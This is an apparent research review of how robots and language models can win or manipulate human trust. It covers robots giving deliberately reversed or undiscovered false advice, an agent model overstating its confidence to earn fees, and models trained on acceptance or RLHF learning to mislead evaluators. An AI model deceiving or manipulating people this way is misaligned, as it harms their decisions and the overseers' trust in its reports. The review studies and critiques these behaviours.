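The deception relies on two assumptions about people. The first is that trust is a single number for the whole robot, so a dropped bottle lowers trust in its handling of glass. The second is that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, which would be hard to maintain if such robots became common. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied the displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who knew that a display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did.

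Real failures also vary more than simulated ones. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), the effect of a failure on trust depended on what went wrong and on whether the robot seemed aware of it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), Violette, Wu and colleagues showed people videos of a robot working, then had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. They found that successes after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability. A robot that staged a failure would therefore have to do so shortly before the risky job, as the simulated planner did.

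People may not object to such deception in principle. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports user studies in which laypeople seemed open to an agent lying when this was guaranteed to benefit the team. A real robot can't guarantee this, and the book warns that people may judge a lie that goes wrong more harshly than an honest mistake.

### Advice for people who do the opposite

Whether deception increases the team's reward can depend on how people behave when they distrust a robot. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on protective gear. Putting on gear takes time, and going without it risks injury. With the researchers' weights, the team loses 61 points at a site with a threat if the person wears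 gear and 110 if not. At an empty site, it loses 50 points with gear and 6 without.

In the simulation, trust is the share of the person's past experience with the robot that was good. A correct recommendation adds 10 units of good experience, and a wrong one adds 20 units of bad. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. The researchers compared two models of what the person does when they don't follow it. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgment. In the reverse-psychology model, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

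Under the disuse model the robot gave honest advice, because following bad advice could only do harm. Under the reverse-psychology model, a person who rejects the advice does the opposite, so the advice still determines what they do. The earlier algebra of team scoring assumed instead that someone who rejects the advice gets the same result whatever it was. If trust is one third, the person does what the robot calculates to be best 67% of the time when the robot reverses its advice, compared with 33% when its advice is honest.

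The robot's best policy is to lower trust even when it starts at a neutral level. At a trust of exactly 0.5, the person is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite, so the robot has no control over the choice. If the person's experience so far totals 150 units, half of it good, one correct recommendation raises trust to 0.53, but one wrong recommendation lowers it to 0.44. Wrong advice moves trust away from 0.5 faster, so it makes the person predictable sooner.

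The next table gives the average results when trust starts at 0.33 and the robot has an accurate sensor. Scores are negative because they count penalties, so a score closer to zero is better. The last two columns come from runs with an added reward for gaining trust.

| Robot assumes distrustful people | What they really do | Score, task reward only | Final trust | Score with trust reward | Final trust |
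|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Ignore the advice | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Ignore the advice | Do the opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |
| Ignore the advice | Ignore the advice | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |

With the task reward alone, a robot that plans for distrustful people to do the opposite of what it recommends scores 110 points more if they do, and 98 points less if they ignore the advice. A robot that couldn't tell how a distrustful person would respond would gain on average only if at least 47% of them did the opposite. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology with each other, but none that people respond to robots by doing the opposite of what they recommend.

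With a poor sensor, the four task-only scores were −791, −803, −876 and −727, in the same order. So an accurate sensor helped when the robot's assumption about the person was right, but not when it was wrong. One study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a robot with the wrong model of its partner's attitude to risk earned less reward for the team, with real partners as well as simulated ones.

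The trust-seeking reward is a bonus for each recommendation that turns out to be right. It is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. It made the robot advise honestly in most situations until the mission was nearly over, though at the final site the robot still reversed its advice to a distrustful person. When the robot assumed that people do the opposite of advice they distrust, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points if the assumption was right and raised it by 46 if people instead ignored bad advice. The bonus therefore also protected the team when the robot's model of the person was wrong. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus made almost no difference to the score.

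### How a reward for trust can favour hidden deception

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found a less reassuring effect in a simulation of Cheat, a card game in which an opponent puts cards face down and says what they are. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises its teammate, who decides whether to accuse the opponent by turning the cards over. When the teammate's trust in the robot is low, the teammate tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises.

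The researchers trained three policies on records of 8,000 games in which the robot had given random advice. The first policy's reward counted only the team's success at the game. The second policy's reward always included trust as well. For the third policy, which they call ToP-ToM, the reward included trust only when trust was below 0.5. None of the rewards included a term for reversed advice. The table shows how often the teammate judged the opponent correctly and how many times the robot successfully used reversed advice on a distrustful teammate.

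| Reward | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, high trust | Reversals when opponent cheated | Reversals when opponent was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team success only | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Trust always included | 54% | 70% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Trust included when low | 42% | 72% | 192 | 1,468 |

The teammate can discover one of the two kinds of reversal more easily than the other. If the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against accusing them, and the distrustful teammate does so anyway. The teammate then sees from the cards that the robot's advice was wrong and trusts it less. If the opponent is honest, the robot recommends an accusation and the teammate declines. The cards stay face down, so the teammate never learns that the advice was false, and trust doesn't change.

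When the teammate's trust was low, including trust in the reward reduced successful reversals from 3,938 to 1,660. But the number that stayed hidden more than tripled, rising from 12% to 88% of the total. A reward for trust penalizes deception only when the person finds out about it. Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between trust and performance, and recommend reversing advice when the teammate won't discover it. By their own accuracy figures, however, the balance is poor. With a distrustful teammate, the ToP-ToM policy led to correct judgments 42% of the time, compared with 53% for random advice.

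### Robots with goals of their own

In these studies the robot and the person share a score, but *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines robots whose goals partly conflict with their partner's. It uses "trust" more narrowly than the other studies, to mean the assumption that a robot acts only to get its job done and isn't trying to influence anyone.

In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. Both earn a point for every plate on the table, but each would rather the other did the carrying. If the person knows that carrying takes the robot little effort, the robot brings all four plates. It scores 2.4 and the person scores 4. If the person is trusting and doesn't know this, the robot brings one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot's score rises to 2.8 and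 the person's falls to 2.

A team score that added the two together would fall from 6.4 to 4.8, so it would penalize this trick. Understanding the robot's incentives protects the person only some of the time. A fully rational person was not fooled by the single plate if they already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot, but was fooled if they had little idea how hard it was.

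Misleading actions can also help both the robot and the person. In another simulation, the two push a table towards a goal. The robot begins by pulling it the wrong way, which leads the person to take over, and both score better than when the robot pushes towards the goal throughout.

Losey and Sadigh also tested misleading behaviour on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pendulum upright with a robot's help. In some trials the robot unbalanced the pendulum at first, to get the volunteers more involved. The volunteers then did more of the balancing, but the pendulum spent less time upright. They also tended to conclude, wrongly, that keeping it upright wasn't the robot's goal. Even so, they felt they understood this robot about as well as one that helped throughout. The researchers set the misleading behaviour by a fixed rule, so the study shows that the tactic can work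 on people but doesn't show that a planner would discover it.

A similar conflict arises when cars compete for space on the road. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, put 30 people in a driving simulator with a robot car that had to merge into their lane 20 times in a row. When the car was predictable and accommodating, drivers increasingly took advantage of it. When it acted unpredictably, they yielded more, but their median trust fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. A version that switched between the two styles made drivers yield about as much as the unpredictable one, with a median trust of 3. The researchers made influencing the driver part of the car's objective, so the study is evidence of what such influence can achieve, not of what a shared score rewards.

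### Team planners and real partners

Chen, Guo, Yu and their colleagues tested their deceptive planners only on simulated people. In each case, the researchers supplied the model of the person that made deception increase the team's reward. More recent experiments have tested trust-aware planners on real people, with milder results.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try alone or ask the person to steer the arm, and the person could interrupt an attempt that looked risky. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help, 0 when the person interrupted it and −4 when it failed. The researchers first fitted a model of trust to data from 33 people. On hard objects, people with high trust let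 the robot try 94% of the time, and people with low trust 43%.

The resulting planner never asked for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asked unless it estimated the probability of high trust to be above about 0.73. In a test with 18 new people, the median team score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. People also reported more trust in the robot that asked.

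The researchers describe the requests as a way to build trust, but the robot's rule can be explained without that aim. The robot succeeds with 75% of hard objects, so an attempt that the person allows is worth 1.25 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking for help. Trying is better only if the person will allow at least 80% of attempts. With the fitted figures, that happens when the probability of high trust reaches 0.73. A robot that considered only the object in front of it would follow the same rule. The experiment is good evidence that adapting to people's trust helps a team, but weaker evidence that the robot gained by changing that trust.

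The requests could still mislead people slightly. A supervisor may think the robot is asking because it is unsure about this particular object, when it is asking because of its estimate of the supervisor's trust.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a version of Guo and colleagues' search mission with 24 students. Their planner used a form of the disuse model, in which people who reject the advice usually choose what looks best to them. In one condition, the robot learned how each person weighed safety against time and adopted the same priorities. Average trust in this robot was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for a robot that didn't learn priorities, and people followed its recommendation at about 36 of 40 sites instead of 28. Performance didn't improve significantly. According to the researchers, people usually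 had enough information to decide for themselves, and the adaptive robot had learned to recommend what they would have chosen anyway, so following its advice more often changed little about what they did.

These results also roughly test the reverse-psychology model. With average trust at 0.42, people who did the opposite whenever they distrusted the robot would have taken its advice at only about 17 sites. The participants actually took it at 28, which fits the disuse model much better. The comparison is only suggestive because a trust rating isn't a probability of following advice, but it doesn't support the assumption that made reversed advice worthwhile.

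A robot can also affect trust by what it tells people after a failure. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, analysed the choices of 16 people who could either send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. When a delivery failed, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers estimated how each affected trust:

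| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was the best way to keep trust high. The researchers advise against using it when the robot is at fault, but they also intend their model to support policies that adjust trust in real time. Whether such a policy would choose denial depends on its objective. In this experiment, a successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned only 12.5 points on average. A planner that maximized the delivery score would therefore do better if people trusted the robot less and would have no reason to falsely deny fault, while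 a planner that maximized trust would choose denial.

Most of these planning models let trust change only with the robot's performance, or with a few actions such as asking for help. People's trust also depends on the robot's manner. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed a robot that teased them with scripted fake handovers, but rated it less reliable and less benevolent than one that simply handed the object over. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) tested 80 people with robots that differed in competence and attentiveness. Of those who worked with an attentive but less competent robot, 68% still expressed high confidence in its abilities. A planner that also controlled how attentive the robot seemed could raise people's reliance on it without improving its performance.

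## Whether language models trained on a listener's decision become honest or merely convincing

A language model has more ways to seem competent than a robot arm does. It can state its confidence as a number, sound brisk or hesitant, add details, list reasons or mention that the question is easy. Any of these can affect whether a person accepts the answer, so training that depends on the person's decision can reinforce them. Common-interest theory predicts that a score based on true outcomes will favour honest signals. Several experiments have tested this prediction on language models.

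### A game between a speaker and a listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early study of this question, set up a game between two language models in which a speaker answered trivia questions in a sentence or two and a listener accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers took 10,000 questions from a public trivia collection and sampled ten answers to each from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The listener was also Mistral-7B, told to pretend it knew nothing about the world and judge only the phrasing. It still tended to accept answers it would have given itself, so the researchers deleted the answer from each response. For example, the listener might see that the speaker was completely sure who wrote *Paradise Lost* without seeing the name the speaker gave.

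The researchers then ranked the four possible outcomes:

| Rank | Speaker's answer | Listener's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best (tied) | Right | Accepts |
| Best (tied) | Wrong | Rejects |
| Middle | Right | Rejects |
| Worst | Wrong | Accepts |

They trained the speaker on pairs of answers to the same question, making the higher-ranked answer more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely.

This ranking treats a wrong answer that sounds doubtful as equal to a right answer that sounds sure, so the training rewards a match between tone and correctness more than correctness itself. If the listener rejects two answers, one right and one wrong, the wrong one ranks higher. The 13,785 training pairs were split equally among five kinds, so a fifth of them favoured a doubtful wrong answer over a doubtful right one. In the loan example, by contrast, a rejected answer earns the team the same amount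 whether it is right or wrong.

The ranking stops a model from doing well by always sounding sure. The researchers later scored human listeners with points that followed the same order. Listeners gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 0.5 for rejecting a right answer, and lost 1 for accepting a wrong one. If a speaker is right 55% of the time, always sounds sure, and listeners accept everything, the average score is 0.10. If it always sounds doubtful and they reject everything, the average is 0.175. If its tone perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones and listeners follow it, the average is 1. The speaker doesn't see the correct answer when it writes, so it can approach that score only if its tone matches whatever evidence it has that it is right.

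### Results with human listeners

Five people recruited online judged the original and trained models' answers to 100 trivia questions. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate and left out cases where people already knew the answer.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
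| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

Both models gave 37 right answers in this sample, so the improvement came from the reliance term, not from better answers. People accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers but only 41% of the trained model's, while accepting right answers about as often as before. If training had only made the model more convincing, people would have accepted more of both its right and wrong answers. The drop in accepted wrong answers is statistically significant, but five people are too few to show how much the effect varies between listeners.

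Training on correctness alone didn't have the same effect. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained comparison models to prefer right answers to wrong ones, regardless of the listener. They then measured how often the simulated listener was more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Original | Trained on correctness | Trained with the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
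| Mistral-7B | 54% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama3-8B | 57% | 63% | 72% |
| Llama3-70B | 53% | 65% | 80% |

The advantage was less consistent for versions of these models already tuned for conversation. The conversational Llama3-8B scored 72% after training with the listener and 71% after training on correctness. The researchers used the same simulated listener for training and evaluation, so these figures partly measure how well the speaker learned to suit that listener. The human results are better evidence that the speaker's signals mean something to people, though the researchers ran that test on only one model.

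The trained models also began to decline questions, even though none of the training examples contained a refusal. Mistral-7B declined 25% of the test questions, compared with under 1% before training and 9% after training on correctness alone. The original model had answered only 33% of these declined questions correctly, compared with 62% of the others, so a refusal was a useful warning. But the refusals also lost about eight right answers for every hundred questions. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* makes this point about abstention in general, and adds that hedged answers are often hard to use in later tasks.

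### When an authoritative tone is informative

When asked what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered "December", gave its confidence as 100%, and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Its confident answers often stressed how easy or obvious the question was. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that this may lead people to accept right answers in the short term but put them off.

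Such a remark is informative if the model makes it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. If it calls the question obvious in 40 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, 80% of the answers with that remark are right, and a listener has good reason to accept them. If it does so in 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the remark carries no information, although it may still persuade people. The ranking penalizes wrong answers that the listener accepts, so it favours the informative pattern.

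But a remark like "Duh" can also work by making disagreement embarrassing, so a listener with good reason to doubt the answer may keep quiet. The training cannot distinguish this pressure from an honest sign of confidence, because it records only whether the listener accepted the answer.

Supporting details raise a similar problem. The researchers found that ordinary models often add invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. The trained model gave more details than the original. The listener was told to ignore its own knowledge, and the ranking checked only the final answer, so a right answer accepted because of a made-up memory ranked as high as one accepted because of a relevant fact. Such training could make details a reliable sign that an answer is right without making the details true.

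Some evidence suggests that the training made responses more truthful overall. On a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, a judging model scored the responses' truthfulness at 0.55, up from 0.27 before training, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone. The informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90, partly because "I don't know" counts as truthful but uninformative.

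### Scoring what the reader believes

A decision to accept or reject reveals little about how sure the listener was. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead scored the probabilities a reader assigns after reading a model's text. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and the reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

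For example, suppose a model writes a clinical note, and its evidence makes condition A 60% likely and condition B 40% likely. If the note leads the doctor to believe exactly that, the average reward is

0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4) ≈ −0.67

If the note overstates the evidence for A so much that the doctor's forecast becomes 90% and 10%, the average reward falls to about −0.98. The exaggeration lowers the model's reward even if the doctor would have treated the patient for A anyway. Under an accept-or-reject score, as in the loan example, exaggeration lowers the reward only if it changes the decision. The logarithmic reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, so only a forecast that matches the true probabilities earns the highest average reward.

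Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They first taught it to express uncertainty by sampling many paragraphs on each question and having another model summarize them, with each claim's confidence based on how often it appeared. They then trained it with the logarithmic reward, using a learned substitute for the reader because collecting a human forecast for every paragraph would have been too expensive.

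Human readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated with this model than with one trained to give correct answers, and about as accurate. The model's text also conveyed a wide range of confidence levels, so it hadn't achieved good calibration by stating its average accuracy every time. Calibration also improved when the model wrote biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on. The researchers attribute a gain in accuracy on that task to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right but less informative.

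This objective rewards text that leaves readers with accurate beliefs, even if the text isn't literally true. If readers discounted every figure, as the suspicious loan officer does, the best-scoring text would exaggerate to compensate. The experiments gave people little reason to discount anything, because the instructions told them to set aside what they knew about the answer and many of the model's statements of confidence were plain percentages. The results are therefore stronger evidence about numbers than about tone.

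More recent methods often target the model's stated numerical confidence directly. According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning aimed at confidence has become the leading way to get more reliable responses. The paper's method compares a model's answers across many questions to find a confidence threshold for a chosen level of risk, then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it. This resembles the LACIE ranking, with a numerical threshold in place of the listener. Without a listener, the model is no longer rewarded for winning one over, but the wording around the number also goes unchecked.

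### Explanations trained on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model using predictions of what real people would decide. Participants read short social-media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Each post came with two to six hints about what to look for, but no verdict. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions using hints from three leading language models, and were right only 51.3% of the time.

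The researchers used these decisions to build a human response model that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" after seeing a post and hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write new hints. Its reward was the logarithm of the predicted chance that a person would decide correctly.

The model saw the post but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only to calculate the reward. Its hints could therefore favour the correct answer only as far as the model could tell from the text who had written the post.

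The researchers tested the hints on new posts with 1,277 people, who made 14,789 decisions. The table gives people's estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and posts.

| What people saw | Overall | AI-written posts | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 50.2% | 45.4% | 55.0% |
| Hints from the untrained model | 51.2% | 42.4% | 59.9% |
| Hints from a model trained on its own accuracy | 54.7% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
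| Hints trained on simulated decisions by a language model | 55.2% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| Hints trained on predicted human decisions | 63.8% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

In a second task, people read speeches from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. They were right 61.7% of the time when they also saw hints from a model trained on predicted human decisions, and 50.7% of the time with the speech alone.

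The model trained on its own accuracy identified the source of 85.6% of the posts, but people who read its hints were right only 54.7% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore did little to help the model convey its conclusions to people.

A language model was also a poor substitute for human readers. With the original hints, it classified 76.4% of the posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people. A hint that is enough for a reader who can already recognize AI writing may not help one who can't. The simulated listener in LACIE had an easier task because it only had to judge whether an answer sounded confident.

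### Better hints or a hidden verdict

The trained hints could have helped people by containing more information or by pushing them harder towards the right answer. Shu and colleagues give the example of an AI-written post whose narrator is "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint can describe this phrase as informal and emotional, which suggests a human author, or as neatly balanced, which suggests an AI. They used a language model to classify which way each set of hints pointed. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the trained model's explanations pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

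A rough calculation suggests that this change in direction, without any increase in persuasiveness, could explain most of the result on AI-written posts. In the original data, people judged these posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% of the time when they pointed towards a human. If the new hints were as persuasive as the old ones but pointed towards AI 81.4% of the time, people would be right on 60.1% of AI-written posts. The actual figure was 60.8%.

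In that sense the hints became more informative, since their direction followed the true source more closely. But much of that information may just be the model's verdict, stated indirectly. A reader who has learned that "balanced" means AI and "informal" means human can follow the hints without noticing anything new in the post. None of the experiment's seven conditions showed people the model's verdict by itself, so the results don't show whether people learned anything from the hints beyond that verdict.

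The logarithm in the reward also affects how strongly the model should persuade readers. Suppose the model is 70% sure that an AI wrote a post, and can use hints to get any share of readers to answer "AI". To get the most correct decisions on average, it should persuade every reader to answer "AI", which makes 70% of decisions correct. The logarithmic reward is highest when only 70% of readers answer "AI", which makes 58% of decisions correct. It therefore favours persuasion in proportion to the model's confidence, while a reward for plain accuracy favours persuading as many readers as possible of the likelier answer. Shu and colleagues suggest comparing the two rewards in future work. Rewarding plain accuracy might help people decide correctly more often, but it would also encourage more one-sided hints.

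Some of the apparent gain appeared only in the response model's predictions. The model predicted that people using the trained hints would be right 71.2% of the time, but the actual unadjusted figure was 63.7%. For hints trained on a language model's simulated decisions, the prediction and the result were both 55.1%. The response model overestimated accuracy only for the hints that the researchers had optimized against it, which suggests that training partly exploited its errors. These hints still helped real people, but longer training against the same response model might produce more wording that scores well without helping anyone.

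### How far framing can move trust

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how much the framing of deliberately misleading explanations can affect trust in AI answers. They had 205 people rate their trust on a seven-point scale. Some explanations defended wrong answers using different combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. For each combination, they compared average trust in the wrong answers with trust in correct answers to the same questions.

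The combination most effective at winning trust for wrong answers used step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. People trusted these wrong answers 0.91 points more than the correct ones. The least effective combined analogies or examples with equations, and people trusted those wrong answers 3.51 points less than the correct ones.

Neither figure isolates the effect of framing, because each compares wrong answers with right ones. The 4.4-point difference between them, more than half the scale, is more useful because both combinations defended wrong answers. It probably overstates the usual effect, because it compares the two extremes, and the second-worst combination was only 1.92 points below the correct answers. Fan and colleagues measured trust ratings, which don't show how often people would have acted on the advice.

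### Measurements that distinguish information from persuasion

The simplest measurement is to count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Informative signals widen the gap between the two rates. In the human test of LACIE, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 40. A team score can't replace this measurement, because a flattering tone can raise the score without widening the gap.

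Researchers can also test individual signals, such as a remark like "Duh". They could measure how much information the remark carries by recording how often answers containing it are right. They could then measure how strongly it affects people by adding or removing it at random while keeping the answers the same. If a model makes the remark equally often with right and wrong answers, any extra acceptance it produces is due to persuasion alone.

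When the model is wrong, an explanation that gives real evidence should help some readers notice that the evidence is weak, whereas a disguised verdict will tend to mislead them. When the original hints in Shu and colleagues' study wrongly suggested that a person had written an AI-written post, 37.3% of decisions were correct. In the later test, people who saw no hints were right on 45.4% of AI-written posts. The comparison involves different people and posts, but it suggests that misleading hints left readers worse off than no hints.

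Researchers could test whether an explanation helps people decide by showing one group the model's probability alone and another group the same probability with the explanation. If both groups decide equally well, the explanation isn't helping. Researchers would also need to check the facts in the explanation, because a listener can accept a right answer for a reason the model made up.

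## What changes when the person's reaction is the score

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could penalize LACIE's speaker for getting a wrong answer accepted because trivia questions come with an answer key. Most organizations that deploy an AI adviser have no answer key, but they can easily record whether people followed the advice and whether they liked it. If they train the system on those records, the person it influences also supplies its score, and much of the argument that a shared goal rewards honesty no longer applies.

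### Three scores for the same advice

A bank could score its loan model on the true outcome (whether the decision was right), on acceptance (whether the officer followed the model) or on satisfaction (whether the officer gave the advice a thumbs-up). In the table, the true-outcome column uses the payoffs from the running example. In the other two columns, an acceptance or a thumbs-up scores one point.

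| What happens | True outcome | Acceptance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer accepts a right label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The officer accepts a wrong label | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The officer doubts the label and solves the case | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The officer solves the case wrongly and the model praises the work | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The satisfaction column assumes that the officer rates the advice straight away, before any borrower has had time to default.

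Suppose the model's label is wrong and the officer is about to solve the case. Persuading the officer to accept the label lowers the true-outcome score by 1.5 points but raises each of the other scores by one point. The last row drops the assumption that the officer is always right when working alone, and shows a case where acceptance and satisfaction scores differ. If the model praises the officer's bad decision, it earns nothing under an acceptance score, because the officer didn't follow the model, but it earns a thumbs-up.

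An acceptance score gives 1 when the person accepts the AI's label and 0 when they solve the case themselves, whether or not the label is right. The accuracy term therefore drops out of the team-scoring formula, and the reliance term always rewards more reliance. Better advice still raises the score, but only to the extent that people can tell it is better and so accept it more often.

### How team scores drift towards people's reactions

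Organizations can unintentionally reward a model for persuading people of wrong answers through the way they measure team utility. For example, team utility subtracts the person's effort, and the easiest way to measure effort is to ask the person. If a friendly message lowers the officer's reported effort on a case from 0.5 to 0.4, the score rises by 0.1, the same gain as from a five-percentage-point improvement in the accuracy of advice that the officer accepts.

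True outcomes are also slow to arrive. A loan can take years to default, so a bank that retrains its model every month may use acceptance rates in the meantime, or ask officers to mark their own decisions as right or wrong. An officer who has been persuaded to accept a wrong label believes it is right, so the bank records a 1 where the true payoff is −1.

Mixing satisfaction and true outcomes in one score weakens the penalty for bad persuasion. If the bank gives satisfaction a weight of 20% and true outcomes 80%, winning the officer's acceptance raises the AI's score whenever the label is more than 62.5% likely to be right, instead of 75%. If satisfaction has a weight above 60%, winning acceptance raises the score even when the label is certainly wrong.

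Some deployed products are already trained on whether users accept their output. Cursor, an AI code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. This threshold works like Bansal and colleagues', but it uses the chance that the suggestion is accepted instead of the chance that it is right.

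The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model had mainly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected, which helps them. Acceptance is a fairly good measure here because a programmer can read a short edit before accepting it, but it becomes a worse measure as advice gets harder to check.

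### An agent paid for every delegation

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse an acceptance score where the user can learn from experience. In each round, the user either does a task herself, for a guaranteed gain of 0.50, or pays an AI agent 0.10 to try it. She nets 0.90 if the agent succeeds and loses the 0.10 if it fails, so she should delegate when its chance of success is above 60%.

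The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. It knows which kind it faces and reports one of the two figures. It earns the 0.10 fee whenever the user delegates, whether it succeeds or fails, and nothing when she does the task herself. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it gets easy tasks. She updates her beliefs after each round, but she sees how well the agent does only when she delegates.

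Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after reporting 85%. The agent could then claim 85% on hard tasks without damaging its reputation.

How much a strategic agent exaggerates depends on its reputation and its patience. If its reputation would survive a failure, it claims 85% on every hard task. If one failure would lose the user's trust, exaggerating earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. With a weight of δ on the current round and 1 − δ on the next, exaggerating on every hard task is worthwhile when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent exaggerates only some of the time. Strategic agents may also understate their confidence, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

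The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent. When told its chance of success on a task was 15%, the model claimed 85% confidence 56% of the time. It almost never understated its confidence on easy tasks. In cases where the theory predicts that the agent will always exaggerate, the model did not always do so, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

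The instructions probably account for much of this. Arghal and colleagues told the model to maximize its fees, called it "strategic" and explained that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true chance of success. They didn't train it on delegation. The rate varied from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt, and a formula stood in for the user. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can recognize and act on the incentive, but weak evidence of how often training on delegation would produce the same behaviour.

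In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers simply asked for it, and 19 points above in the game. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers also fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, so its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

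A wary user can only partly undo the harm from this exaggeration. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports from the first test at face value would lose 68% of the potential gain from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss, because a report of "85%" no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones.

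Rewarding the agent only when it succeeds wouldn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If we ignore effects on its reputation, claiming 85% on a hard task would still score 0.015 on average, while an honest report would score zero because the user would do the task herself. If the agent instead shared the user's payoff, the same exaggeration would lower its score from 0.50 to 0.05. A score based on true outcomes must therefore also count what the person achieves alone, as team utility does.

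### Evaluators who cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict how people will judge an output, then train a language model to earn high predicted scores. This rewards the language model for answers that look right to people.

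Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments on this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. They also trained a small coding model, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

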